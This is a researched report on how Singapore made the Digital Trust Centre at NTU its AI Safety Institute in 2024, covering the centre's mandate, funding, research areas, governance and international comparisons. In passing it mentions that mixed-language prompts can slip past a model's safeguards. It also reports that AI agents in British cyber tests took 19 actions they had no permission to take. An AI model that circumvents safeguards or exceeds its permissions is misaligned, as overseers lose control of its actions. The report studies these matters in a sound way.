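# The designation of the Digital Trust Centre as Singapore's AI Safety Institute in 2024

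## What the Digital Trust Centre was and how it was designated in May 2024

On 22 May 2024 the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the statutory board that develops and regulates Singapore's digital and media sectors, designated the Digital Trust Centre (DTC) as the country's AI safety institute. The DTC, a research centre at Nanyang Technological University (NTU), was then almost two years old. It works on what Singapore calls trust technologies, which are tools that support privacy, identity, fairness, safety and accountability in digital systems. The centre kept its name and existing programme alongside the new role, which is usually shortened to Singapore AISI.

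### What an AI safety institute is

An AI safety institute is a publicly backed technical body that tests advanced AI systems, researches their risks and advises government, usually without the power to regulate. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, around the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compares such bodies in seven jurisdictions and groups the British, American and Japanese institutes together as a first wave. These three are technical institutions inside government that deal only with the safety of advanced AI and cannot regulate. They mainly carry out safety evaluations, in which they run an AI system through a range of tasks to learn what it can do and how it behaves where the risks are serious, such as in cyberattacks or the misuse of biology.

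The British institute grew out of a government taskforce on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government tasked it with evaluating advanced systems, carrying out basic safety research, and passing information between government, companies, researchers and foreign partners. The first evaluations were to cover abilities that could help a criminal or a weapons-maker, effects on society such as bias and manipulation, how well a model's safeguards stood up to attack, and signs that a system might escape human control, such as a capacity to deceive its operators or copy itself. The institute would not certify any system as safe, and it would not be responsible for decisions to release one.

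The U.S. Department of Commerce (2023) announced in the press release *At the Direction of President Biden* that the American institute would be part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency. Its work was therefore mainly to develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models and for authenticating AI-generated content, but it was also to provide environments in which researchers could test models. Araujo and colleagues put the British institute's funding at about £100 million up to 2030, while the American institute had $10 million and a staff of around a dozen.

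Britain made an existing taskforce permanent, and the United States set up its unit inside an older agency, but both units had new names and were devoted entirely to advanced AI. Six months later, Singapore instead gave the role to an existing centre, the Digital Trust Centre.

Singapore had dealings with the British institute from its first day. In the UK government's press release of 2 November 2023, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, Josephine Teo, Singapore's Minister for Communications and Information, agreed that governments should be able to test frontier systems and announced a partnership to build tools for doing so. She named IMDA as the Singaporean partner and did not mention the DTC.

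### The centre before the designation

Teo had launched the DTC herself on 1 June 2022 at ATxAI, the artificial intelligence conference within the yearly Asia Tech x Singapore event. According to IMDA's *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment* (2022), IMDA and the National Research Foundation (NRF), the government body that funds research, together provided S$50 million. The grant was part of Research, Innovation and Enterprise 2025, a national research plan to which the government had committed S$25 billion, according to Asia Tech x Singapore's *Singapore Grows Trust in the Digital Environment* (2022).

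Accounts of the centre's start differ over which of three dates they use. Teo announced the launch on 1 June 2022, and the grant started on 1 October. The executive director, Professor Lam Kwok Yan, gives the launch date as 1 November 2022 in his message on the Digital Trust Centre's *About Us* page, where he also describes the S$50 million as an investment over five years. Most likely, the minister announced the centre some months before it received its money and opened. Five years from the start of the grant would end in autumn 2027.

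In 2022 IMDA gave the centre four tasks: to support research on trust technologies at Singapore's universities and research institutes, to help academics and companies turn that research into products, to run a sandbox (a controlled setting in which businesses could try out ways of sharing data), and to train 100 researchers and engineers. This was the programme of an industrial research centre, and much of it concerned making firms comfortable moving data around in Singapore. The DTC's first international project was of the same kind. On the day of the launch, IMDA signed an agreement with a Montreal centre of expertise on AI to develop privacy-enhancing technologies, which let people analyse data without exposing it, and the DTC was to carry out the work.

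In 2022, Biometric Update's *Singapore to foster digital identity trust with new research center* listed the Digital Trust Centre's four research fields as trusted analysis, digital identity, accreditation and computation. The centre's home page still listed the same four in November 2026. On *About us*, a separate page about the safety institute, the centre has since matched each field to qualities that a safe AI system should have.

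| Research field | What the DTC works on | Qualities of safe AI later matched to it |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted analysis | Drawing findings from sensitive datasets while keeping the data private | Privacy |
| Trusted accreditation | Ways to evaluate the trustworthiness of digital products and services, including the fairness of AI | Safe, explainable, fair |
| Trusted compute | The limits of trusted computation across distributed systems | Secure and resilient, valid and reliable |
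| Trusted identity | Verifying and authenticating digital identities and assets | Accountable, transparent |

AI testing came under trusted accreditation and was already part of the plan at the centre's launch. Teo spoke there of algorithms to evaluate the trustworthiness of systems, and IMDA gave privacy tools and technologies that "verify and explain the expected performance of AI systems" as two examples of what the country should invest in. The matching in the right-hand column was made after the designation and shows how the centre fitted an existing programme to a new role. Privacy research done for banks or hospitals is not research on advanced AI just because a table connects the two.

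Singapore's best-known work on AI testing is AI Verify, a framework and software toolkit that companies can use to check their own AI systems. It was announced together with the DTC in June 2022, but according to IMDA's *Trust Tech* page, it was developed by IMDA and the Personal Data Protection Commission, the privacy regulator, not the DTC. The testing it offered also differed considerably from what the British institute later took up. For example, one early user, a Singaporean start-up that sells AI for recruitment, ran the toolkit to check its software for bias.

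The Digital Trust Centre's public activities before May 2024 also suggested a centre for privacy, identity and cybersecurity with a side interest in trustworthy AI. Its *News & Events* list for 2023 and early 2024 includes a master's programme in cybersecurity with Mastercard, a visit from INTERPOL and the Dutch police, a digital forensics workshop and a summit of digital trust centres in Switzerland. Only one headline from before May 2024 mentions AI, and it concerns the economy. However, headlines are limited evidence of the centre's research, and the DTC did have people working on the evaluation of AI.

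### From 21 to 31 May 2024

The occasion for the designation was the AI Seoul Summit, the successor to the Bletchley Park summit, which South Korea and Britain hosted on 21 and 22 May. Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024), in *Prime Minister Lawrence Wong's Participation in the Artificial Intelligence Seoul Summit*, announced that Wong would join the leaders' session on the first day by video. Janil Puthucheary, a senior minister of state in Teo's ministry, represented Singapore in Seoul. The foreign ministry did not mention a safety institute.

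At that session the leaders of ten countries, including Singapore, and the European Union adopted the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea published the same day. In this short, non-binding text, the leaders declared a "shared ambition" to develop an international network that would speed up the science of AI safety. They listed steps that members might take: sharing information about what models can do and where they fail, monitoring harms and incidents, and exchanging or jointly building evaluations and datasets. They also commended the work done "to create or expand" public or government-backed institutions for AI safety. The word "expand" fits Singapore, which gave an existing centre a new role, but it fits the American institute about as well, and there is no evidence that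 anyone drafted the phrase with Singapore in mind.

On the same day, in *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*, the UK government twice counted Singapore among the countries that already had an institute, alongside the United States and Japan. IMDA had not yet published anything. Singapore may have made its decision earlier and told its partners. Alternatively, the British may have been counting generously. They had partnered with IMDA on testing frontier models since November, they did not name the DTC, and they had an interest in showing that others had followed their lead. The first explanation is more natural because the designation came a day later, but nothing published so far settles the question.

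IMDA followed with its own announcement on 22 May, a factsheet titled *Digital Trust Centre Designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (IMDA, 2024). NTU published a notice the same day, *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (Digital Trust Centre, 2024). One sentence in the notice identifies IMDA as the body that had "established" the centre in its new role. Also on 22 May, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union issued the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024). Singapore was again among the signatories.

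The British government was the first to refer in print to a Singaporean institute, but IMDA designated the DTC and announced the designation. Teo's part is easy to overstate because she was the responsible minister and had launched the centre. There is no known statement by her from 22 May. Her earliest known remark on the subject came nine days later, when she returned to the ATxAI conference. In her *Opening Keynote by Minister Josephine Teo at Asia Tech x Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Teo said that the DTC "has been designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute" and would join the international network. She spent only three or four sentences on this, in a passage on research as one of several means of governing AI. She gave far more time to Project Moonshot, a new extension of AI Verify for testing generative AI.

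Because the designation was made quietly, others recorded it inconsistently. *The AI Seoul Summit* (2024), a summary of the summit by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, lists Japan, South Korea and Canada as announcing new institutes but leaves out Singapore. Later that year, CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) included Singapore but dated its institute to early 2024, together with those of Japan and the European Union.

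### Why "renaming" is the wrong word

The DTC kept its name after the designation and was still called the Digital Trust Centre in November 2026. It still described itself as the national centre for trust technologies, with the same four tasks and S$50 million grant. It had added a five-year joint laboratory with the payments company Ant International to work on privacy-enhancing technologies. The centre now describes AI safety as one part of trust technologies.

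Araujo and colleagues came closer when they wrote that Singapore had "repurposed an existing government body" to focus more on safety and evaluations, but this needs two corrections. The DTC is part of a university and is funded by the government, which is not quite what most readers understand by a government body. "Repurposed" also usually implies that the old purpose was dropped, whereas the DTC kept all of its old ones. The researchers listed research as the centre's only activity, while the three first-wave institutes had all carried out evaluations, and they found too little information to judge whether the DTC had really become an institute of the same type.

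Official descriptions differ on how the DTC and the Singapore AISI are related. On its home page the DTC "houses" the Singapore AISI, and elsewhere it is the institute's "home", which suggests that the institute is a unit within the centre. The institute's own *About Us* page presents the DTC itself as the designated institute, in partnership with IMDA. The difference affects any count of the institute's staff or estimate of its budget. If the DTC is the institute, the whole S$50 million is the institute's money, including what pays for work on digital identity, but if the DTC only houses it, the institute's share could be a small part of that sum. Neither IMDA nor NTU has published a figure for that share.

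On either reading, the Singaporean institute sits within a broader remit than the British or American models did. In *The AI Safety Institute Network* (2024), the Centre for Future Generations grouped the DTC with the European Union's AI Office among the bodies whose wider scope obliges them to weigh safety against other aims, such as innovation and the adoption of AI. The DTC had such aims before it was designated as the safety institute, as helping companies to digitalise had been part of its job since 2022.

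## The stated mandate and the four research areas

IMDA's *About Trust Technologies* sets out the Singapore AISI's official mandate in two sentences. The Digital Trust Centre was to address gaps in the science of AI safety, drawing on Singapore's existing work in AI evaluation and testing. It was also to bring the country's researchers together, work with other countries' safety institutes, and provide "science-based input to our work in AI governance". The centre uses the same wording on NTU's website, including "our work", although AI governance is the government's work, not a university centre's. IMDA most likely wrote the text and the centre copied it.

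Both bodies name the same four research areas: testing and evaluation; safe model design, development and deployment; content assurance; and governance and policy. The DTC calls them "initial areas of interest", so it probably expected them to change.

### What the mandate leaves out

As is usual for such institutes, the mandate includes no power to compel companies to give access to their models and no duty to test models before release. This fits Singapore's general approach. Companies use AI Verify voluntarily, for example, according to *Exploration of AI Evaluation Regimes*, from the National University of Singapore's law faculty. The government was still seeking access to advanced models by agreement in June 2026, when IMDA and Microsoft signed a memorandum on AI safety. TechNode Global reported that the two would work with the institute on a framework for giving governments and infrastructure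 operators access to frontier models for purposes such as safety testing. They planned to start with a white paper, which suggests no general arrangement existed yet.

The mandate also does not define which AI systems it covers. This omission matters more because the British and American institutes dealt only with advanced AI. The Digital Trust Centre's safety concerns include both large generative models, whose failures could affect national security, and malfunctions in "traditional AI", such as models that make predictions from historical data.

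The Digital Trust Centre (DTC) came closest to a definition in its *Innovation Grant Call*, which opened on 17 June 2024, less than four weeks after the designation. The call offered teams of researchers and companies up to S$1 million for 12 months. Under "Safe AI", which it equated with the risks of frontier AI to society and public safety, it listed harmful content, value alignment (getting a model to act in line with human values), disinformation, hallucination, copyright and risks in the supply of data. Of these, only value alignment is close to the British institute's concern with cyberattacks, weapons and loss of human control.

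### Testing and evaluation

Evaluators test generative models in two main ways. In benchmarking, they ask the model a fixed set of questions and score its answers. In red teaming, they act as hostile users and try to make the model break its rules. IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation, an open-source body that Singapore set up to develop testing tools, judged in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024) that these methods fell far short of a robust assessment. Evaluators had to tailor many tests to individual models, which made results hard to compare, and they had too few tests for dangerous capabilities.

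Another problem is that a benchmark can measure its own wording. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *GenderCARE*, noted that tests for gender bias built from sentence templates can give different results when someone rephrases the template without changing its meaning. Their alternative, which is on the DTC's publication list, works as follows:

1. Researchers collect pairs of descriptions for each gender group, one biased and one favourable. The groups include transgender and non-binary people, whom most earlier tests left out.
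2. They show the model a pair and instruct it to choose one description and write a text with it.
3. They calculate how often the model chooses the biased description, how harmful its text is towards the group, and how positive the text's sentiment is.

Tang and colleagues then tried to reduce the bias. They wrote texts with favourable descriptions of every group, had experts and GPT-4 check them, and used them to retrain a small part of each model. Across 17 openly available models, measured bias fell by more than 35% on average, while scores on two general language tests changed by less than 2%. Some improvement on the new benchmark was to be expected because the training texts drew on the same descriptions, but the models also improved on three older benchmarks.

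This study is careful work on a real harm, but its largest models had 13 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024, so it is far from a test of the most advanced AI. Most of its authors worked at Chinese universities, while two were at NTU and one was at a Singaporean research agency, so the DTC's list covers more than its own staff's work.

The Digital Trust Centre's *Research Grant Call*, which opened in June 2023, offered up to S$2 million over three years for research into ways to test AI models for fairness, explainability, robustness and hallucination. The centre's current research topics go somewhat further and include automated red teaming, in which one language model writes prompts to attack another.

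### Safe model design, development and deployment

A developer can stop an image generator from producing violent or explicit pictures by adding a filter, but anyone who has the code can remove it. Changing the model itself so that it no longer produces such pictures is more secure. *Set You Straight* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this, developed at NTU.

The method applies to diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at each of, say, 50 steps. At every step the model makes one prediction, *u*, without the user's prompt and another with it. Subtracting *u* from the second prediction gives *d*, which points towards what the prompt describes. The generator then uses *u* + *s* × *d*, where *s* is the strength of the push towards the prompt. The early steps determine the layout of the picture and the later ones fill in the details.

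Some earlier methods pushed the model away from the unwanted concept at every step, which often distorted the picture. Others steered it towards a substitute that researchers had to choose by hand. When one such method replaced "cat" with "forest", complex scenes became incoherent. Li and colleagues found that they could leave the early steps alone and use *u* − *s* × *d* in the later ones, which removes the unwanted content but keeps the layout natural. If the switch comes too early, the structure falls apart, and if it comes too late, only fine details change.

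To build this behaviour into a model, the researchers retrain it:

1. They use GPT-4 to write many prompts about the concept, run them with different random starting points, and record which of the model's parameters matter most each time.
2. They keep only the parameters that appear in every record. After about 100 records this set hardly changes.
3. They retrain these parameters so that the model follows the prompt in the early steps and turns away from it in the later ones.
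4. During the retraining they hold the prediction without a prompt as close as possible to the original, to protect everything else the model can draw.

When Li and colleagues skipped the last step and removed 100 celebrities at once, the model also became worse at drawing other celebrities.

According to NTU, Adams Kong, a co-author, leads a project on the risks of diffusion models and received a DTC research grant for it. The centre planned to announce the results of its 2023 grant call that November, so it most likely chose the project before it became a safety institute. The DTC now lists the project as relevant to the institute's work on red teaming.

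IMDA describes this research area as covering practices throughout the life of an AI system. Erasing a concept from a finished model is only a small part of that. The nearest example for deployment is a Singapore Management University project on safeguarding large models, listed in the Digital Trust Centre's *Grant Calls*.

### Content assurance

Content assurance deals with the risks of AI-generated material, especially the difficulty of telling whether a person or a machine made it. A common answer is watermarking. An algorithm hides an invisible signal in an image when a company's model generates it, and another algorithm can later scan for that signal. IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation pointed out in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* that there was no common standard, so only the company that had inserted a watermark could read it. An alternative is to attach a cryptographically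 protected record of a file's origin and edits, but users can remove it. Cao (2025) reviewed methods for text, images and audio in *Watermarking for AI Content Detection* and listed deliberate attacks and the lack of standards among the main unsolved problems.

The DTC lists watermarking among its research topics, both for recognising AI-generated content and for tracing harmful material to its creator. However, no title in its *Our Publications* or among the projects it has funded mentions watermarking. The closest match is a 2025 paper on attacks against detectors of AI-generated text, by Tu, Kang and colleagues, including the centre's director, Lam Kwok Yan. A detector estimates from the text itself whether a machine wrote it, and an attacker alters the sentences until the estimate is wrong. Such research helps show how reliable detectors are, but it does not provide a way to certify content.

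### Governance and policy

The task here is to turn scientific results into guidance or rules. A government cannot determine from a test score alone how much risk to accept. In the *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI*, IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation outlined a route from results to rules. Testers first agree on common benchmarks and methods, and developers build shared tools for applying them. Standards organisations such as ISO then codify the mature tests, and eventually an accreditation scheme confirms that outside testers are competent and independent. The two bodies left policymakers to decide what level of risk should trigger extra oversight of a model, the kind of question on which a government would want scientific advice.

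The DTC's public lists contain no paper or grant that is clearly about AI governance. None of the nine research and eight innovation projects in its grant list has governance or policy as its subject. The closest evidence of governance work is that IMDA and the foundation thanked the centre for feedback on their framework, though the centre may have given it before the designation. The gap probably exists because IMDA makes the policy itself and a separate national programme funds research on AI governance, as described in AI Singapore's *AI Research-Governance Joint Grant Call 2025* (2025).

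Project titles are only a rough guide to what the grants fund. One of the innovation grants went to NUS for a "Blockchain-Enabled AI Safety and Verification Framework". Hanzhang Qin credited that grant in *Automated Reformulation of Robust Optimization via Memory-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), which is about using language models to formulate optimisation problems and is not obviously about safety.

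### How closely the research areas follow government policy

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework (Generative AI)* (2024) says that IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation proposed their framework in January 2024. They published the final version on 30 May, eight days after the designation. The framework is guidance rather than law; the Civil Service College's *Governing AI* calls it a useful reference. The table matches the framework's nine dimensions to the institute's research areas by subject.

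| Dimension of the framework | Matching research area |
|---|---|
| Accountability | None |
| Data | None, though the DTC's older privacy research is relevant |
| Trusted development and deployment | Safe model design, development and deployment; testing and evaluation |
| Incident reporting | None |
| Testing and assurance | Testing and evaluation |
| Security | Safe model design, development and deployment, in part |
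| Content provenance | Content assurance |
| Safety and alignment research | Testing and evaluation; safe model design, development and deployment |
| AI for public good | None |

Governance and policy has no row of its own because it concerns the whole framework. The research areas cover the technical dimensions and leave out those that depend mainly on law, company procedures or public spending, such as who should compensate users for harm. This division is sensible for a research centre. IMDA was responsible for both texts, so the overlap probably reflects common authorship more than a decision by the DTC to follow the framework.

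The *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI*, by IMDA and the foundation, called for research on future catastrophic risks, including early tests for whether a model can copy itself or carry out long plans. The research topics that the DTC has published for the institute include neither ability. One of those topics, equipping language models with specialist knowledge, would mainly make them more useful.

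### Changes between 2024 and 2026

The institute's website has since presented its work under different headings. The list on its *Our Work* page in July 2025 came after the original four areas and before the headings that the Digital Trust Centre and IMDA used in August 2026.

| 2024 | July 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and evaluation | Testing; engineering tools | Technical testing, both multilingual and agentic |
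| Safe model design, development and deployment | Partly under research | No heading |
| Content assurance | No heading | No heading |
| Governance and policy | Policy making | No heading |
| Cooperation with other institutes, in the mandate only | Under testing | International partnerships |
| Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Societal impact studies |

Testing thus became more prominent and more specific. Multilingual testing checks whether a model is as safe and reliable in other languages as in English. In IMDA's *Redefining AI Safety for a Multimodal and Multicultural World* (2026), Mohan Kankanhalli, the director of the NUS AI Institute, explained that users can get around a model's safeguards by mixing languages within one prompt. Lam added that a correct reply can still offend, since criticism of a monarchy, for example, is ordinary in some societies but unacceptable in others. He recommended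 testing cultural acceptability in a familiar language before testing other languages, because evaluators who test both at once cannot easily tell whether culture or language caused a failure.

Agentic testing covers AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks with little supervision and may, for example, leak private data. The studies of societal impact are the clearest addition, and cover emotional dependence on AI and cognitive offloading, which means leaving one's thinking to a machine.

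Safe model design, content assurance, and governance and policy are no longer headings. The 2025 research heading, which included interpretability (the study of how models work internally), machine unlearning and mathematical proofs of safety, is also gone. The work has not necessarily stopped, since the DTC's 2026 publications include a paper on reducing hallucinations in models that process both images and text, and the institute still describes its work as advancing AI governance.

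No published document explains why the headings changed. IMDA came closest in its 2026 article, which gave three reasons for urgency: companies were adopting AI faster than ways to govern it, agents were creating new security risks, and fields such as healthcare and law needed their own tests. These are good reasons to test agents, but they don't explain why content assurance was dropped or why societal impact studies were added.

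In November 2026 the Digital Trust Centre's home page at NTU still listed the four areas from 2024. The page may be out of date, or the university's website may describe the research programme while the institute's website describes what the DTC and IMDA do together. The second explanation fits the DTC's publications better, since they still cover topics well beyond testing.

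## Who does what, and why the institute sits in a university

IMDA and the Digital Trust Centre (DTC) run the Singapore AISI together. On the institute's website, the DTC calls IMDA the "overall government agency" for the institute. IMDA develops baseline policy and deals with foreign governments and other safety institutes, while the DTC leads the technical work with IMDA as its partner.

### The government's half of the institute

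The DTC is hosted by a university, but IMDA also has its own technical staff. Wan Sie Lee is its cluster director for AI governance and safety, according to Singapore Conference on AI's *Wan Sie LEE* (2025). Seok Min, a research lead at IMDA, has worked on AI safety and trust technologies since 2021. According to IMDA's *From Labs to Policy* (2025), her team built the first prototype of Project Moonshot, the toolkit for testing language models, within weeks with an intern's help. The institute now uses Moonshot in joint tests with its foreign counterparts. CSIS counted it among the tools that safety institutes had produced since their launch, but Teo released it to the public only nine days after the designation, so most of the work must have come earlier.

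Lam Kwok Yan is executive director of both the DTC and the institute. He is also a professor and an associate vice president at NTU, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *Kwok Yan LAM* (2025). IMDA directs enquiries about the institute to an NTU address.

Outside observers have tended to describe only one of the two halves. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), in *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, listed IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation as the institute's parent bodies, while CSIS described its home as part of NTU.

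The government signs the agreements. In November 2024 Teo and Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, signed a memorandum on AI safety. It covered IMDA and the British technology department as well as the two countries' institutes, according to *Singapore and UK governments partner on AI safety efforts* (Thian). IMDA signed the agreement with Microsoft in June 2026. In October Teo's ministry, by then called the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), signed one with the AI company Anthropic on evaluating its models, according to *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* (Koh, 2026). Araujo and colleagues had expected the DTC to represent Singapore at the first meeting of the international network in November 2024, but the published division of labour gives that job to IMDA.

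Two other bodies do work that an AI safety institute might have done. The AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of IMDA, was to start accrediting commercial AI testing firms in the third quarter of 2026, according to GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026). The Cyber Security Agency leads on the cyber risks of advanced models. In May 2026 members of parliament asked about Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit software flaws by itself. MDDI (2026) replied that the agency led the assessment with other government bodies and industry experts. The reply did not mention the institute. The British institute, by contrast, has had cyberattacks as a core subject from the start.

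### Money and staff after the designation

Nobody has announced any new money for the institute. In November 2026 the Digital Trust Centre still named the S$50 million grant of October 2022 as the funding for its work. Teo said on 31 May 2024 that the government was "strengthening" the centre, but she gave no sum.

About a third of the grant's five years had passed when the DTC was designated. If the DTC had spent the money evenly, it would have had about S$33 million left for all its work, but CFG noted in 2024 that the actual remainder was unknown. Araujo and colleagues also called the current funding unclear, but they took their figures from CFG, so theirs is not an independent finding.

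Figures of about S$10 million a year for the institute most likely come from dividing the grant by five. Aw's *Singapore to invest in and grow digital trust capabilities* describes the grant as money for digital trust as a whole, so these figures are probably too high as an estimate of the institute's share. They could be too low as an estimate of everything Singapore spends on the institute's work, because they leave out IMDA's own staff.

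The S$10 million figure is easy to confuse with CSIS's estimate that the network's members typically have yearly budgets of around US$10 million. At the exchange rate CFG used, S$10 million is about US$7.4 million. Canada's government promised its institute C$50 million, or about US$36 million. That is almost the same as the DTC's US$37 million, but the comparison can mislead because the Canadian money was for AI safety alone. Britain was spending some £50 million a year, according to CSIS.

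Neither IMDA nor NTU has published a headcount for the institute. CSIS reported in late 2024 that Singapore was still hiring, while the more established institutes had about 20 to 30 staff each.

The government has since committed more than S$1 billion to public AI research from 2025 to 2030 (MDDI, 2026), with responsible AI as one of the priorities (Malay Mail, 2026). Some of this money may reach the DTC, but no known allocation names the institute.

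### The reasons the government gave

Teo's speech of 31 May 2024 is the closest thing to an official explanation. Teo said that Singapore had no general AI law and "no immediate plans" for one because existing laws already dealt with some of the harms. For example, the government could order a correction to false news online whether a person or a machine had written it. Teo also said that for other harms it was more efficient to update a law, as Singapore had done when it made threats to distribute intimate images, including deepfakes, a specific offence.

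She considered it much harder to prevent harm through better design. When companies first sold cars to the public, she said, nobody understood all the risks or knew all the measures that could reduce them. Researchers therefore had to find and validate such measures for AI, which would later allow new laws to be "grounded on evidence". She named the DTC and a new centre for online safety among the centres building this knowledge.

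This explains why Singapore wanted a research body and was content for it to have no regulatory powers, but not why that body should be in a university. Britain also relied on voluntary commitments from AI companies, and its institute did research from inside a ministry. Teo was introducing testing tools for companies that use AI, not defending the choice of NTU, when she said in the speech that it was not enough for these capabilities "to reside solely within governments or developers of AI", though the line could be taken as a reason for that choice.

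No minister, IMDA official or DTC director is known to have publicly explained why Singapore did not found a new agency. The known parliamentary replies on AI deal with other matters, such as watermarking, research funds and cyber risk. Lam's remarks in IMDA's *Redefining AI Safety* (2026) concern the scope of AI safety, particularly social norms.

Teo's own comparison gives a reason to dispute the argument for evidence before rules. Drivers had licences and speed limits decades before seatbelts became compulsory, so a government can make some rules while research continues. Teo (2026) gave her best answer later, in *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*, when she warned that badly targeted requirements could slow innovation and give citizens "a false promise" of protection. The disagreement is therefore about whether weak early rules are better than none, which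 depends on how good the tests are. In the same month as Teo's remarks, MDDI (2026) told parliament that testing standards were "still developing".

By the autumn of 2026 Teo had moved closer to regulation. In September she compared AI with civil aviation, which relies on thousands of standards and regulations, and wrote that "we will need similar set-ups for AI" in time. *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* (Lee, 2026) reported that she still wanted more research and testing first, and that she cited the institute as part of that effort. In October the government was considering tighter rules or other protections for the riskiest uses, according to *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (CNA, 2026). If Singapore adopts something like aviation regulation, it will need a body to inspect and enforce, and a university centre is not an obvious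 choice.

### The reasons one can infer

Singapore most likely chose the DTC because it was a suitable centre that already existed and had money. The DTC had more than three years of its grant left, a system for awarding research funds and some people working on AI evaluation. The European Union similarly financed its AI Office at first with €46.5 million from existing budgets. Singapore was willing to set up new centres, as it did for online safety, but it may have seen no need for another one here.

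Speed is a weaker explanation for the choice of host. An existing centre could take on the role at once, and the designation came one day after the leaders in Seoul agreed to develop an international network. But Singapore did not need an institute to take part. South Korea only announced its plans for one at the summit, and Kenya and Australia joined the network before making clear whether they would have an institute. Singapore also already had a research partnership with the British institute. The government mentioned it in a parliamentary reply of November 2023, reproduced in the Leader of the Opposition's *Government's Approach and Policy on Governing Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development* (2023). The wish to have something to show in Seoul may explain the date of the announcement better than it explains the choice of host.

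A university also offers access to academic staff. The Digital Trust Centre lists six research projects as relevant to the institute. Three are on its own campus at NTU, two are at A*STAR, a public research agency, and one is at the National University of Singapore (NUS). A new agency could have funded the same people through grants, but the centre had the advantage of already doing so.

Singapore often places national research programmes in universities or research agencies. AI Singapore, the national AI programme, is at NUS, and the new centre for online safety is at A*STAR. Lam had directed a centre for privacy-preserving technologies since 2018. This pattern makes the choice of NTU unsurprising and fits well with the explanation based on existing funds, but it doesn't show that anyone considered and rejected a new agency.

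### How other countries host their institutes

Singapore's choice was less unusual than a comparison with only Britain and the United States would suggest. *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024) contrasts the American institute, which sits in a standards body, with Singapore's, which sits in an existing university centre, and the European Union's, which has legal powers.

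| Jurisdiction | Current name | Host | Power to regulate AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | AI Security Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | No |
| United States | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | National Institute of Standards and Technology | No |
| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency, a government agency | No |
| South Korea | Korea AI Safety Institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a government-funded research body | No |
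| European Union | AI Office | European Commission | Yes, under the AI Act |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | Digital Trust Centre at NTU, with IMDA as the responsible agency | No, though IMDA regulates digital and media businesses |

South Korea is the closest parallel, because it also chose a research organisation. But it set up a new institute within that organisation, while Singapore gave the role to an existing centre that kept its other work. The European Union also gave the role of a safety institute to a body that already had another job, its AI Office, which was originally meant to apply the AI Act.

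Britain and the United States dropped "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025, while Singapore, Japan and South Korea kept it. In January 2026 a member of the House of Lords complained that the British government had "inexplicably renamed" its institute and muddled two distinct concepts, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026). British testing was still voluntary in August 2026, although the government had not ruled out requiring it by law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

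### What analysts made of the choice

CFG thought a new institution could be faster and more flexible, while an existing one had established processes and expertise but might be more bureaucratic. Its main example of that risk was the European AI Office, which still had no head of AI safety or chief scientist more than 104 days after its launch. CFG did not think Singapore had the same problem. It noted that Singapore had already red-teamed a frontier model, and suggested that the AI Verify Foundation provided the flexibility that a new institution would have had. Both points concern Singapore's system as a whole, so they are weaker evidence that the DTC itself was quick.

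CFG's other concern is that the DTC's wider scope makes safety compete with innovation. The usual reply is that the two aims support each other. CSIS quoted Elizabeth Kelly, then head of the American institute, as saying that safety promotes trust, which promotes adoption and innovation. Teo has made much the same argument, saying that Singapore builds no aircraft but could not be an air hub without caring about their safety. A broad centre is also less open to the opposite criticism, recorded by Araujo and colleagues, that the first institutes specialised too much and might neglect fairness, bias or innovation.

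But shared aims do not create extra staff. CFG's concern will remain open until the DTC publishes how it divides its money and people.

CSIS said more generally that the kind of host may affect an institute's focus and capacity, and therefore what it can contribute to the network. It did not say that a university was a bad host, and it named Singapore, with the United States and Britain, as one of the more mature members, which could take on greater responsibilities. It also described the Singaporean institute as still hiring and setting its priorities.

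A university may be good at research but less suited to secret or urgent work, such as testing an unreleased model's ability to attack computer networks. The British institute does such work. In July 2026 it ran 122 cyber tests of agents using models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and recorded 19 actions that the agents had no permission to take. In Singapore, MDDI told parliament in May that without access to Mythos the government could not test the model itself and had to rely on published evaluations, threat intelligence and contact with AI companies.

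The choice of NTU probably did not cause this. Anthropic had limited Mythos to selected partners, and the whole government lacked access, not only the university. Koh reported that Singapore did not get priority access to Anthropic's unreleased models even after the October agreement. A new agency would have faced the same obstacle unless it had more influence with the companies. Mohanty and Bharadwaj cared less about where the institutes were hosted than about whether their frameworks would be compatible.

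In October 2024, Araujo and colleagues could not yet tell whether Singapore's body was similar to the first institutes, but more is known now. By their criteria, the Singapore AISI is clearly technical. It is governmental through IMDA but not through NTU, and the DTC's remit is much broader than advanced AI. The designation did, however, avoid a problem they reported elsewhere, that a new institute may duplicate the work of existing bodies.

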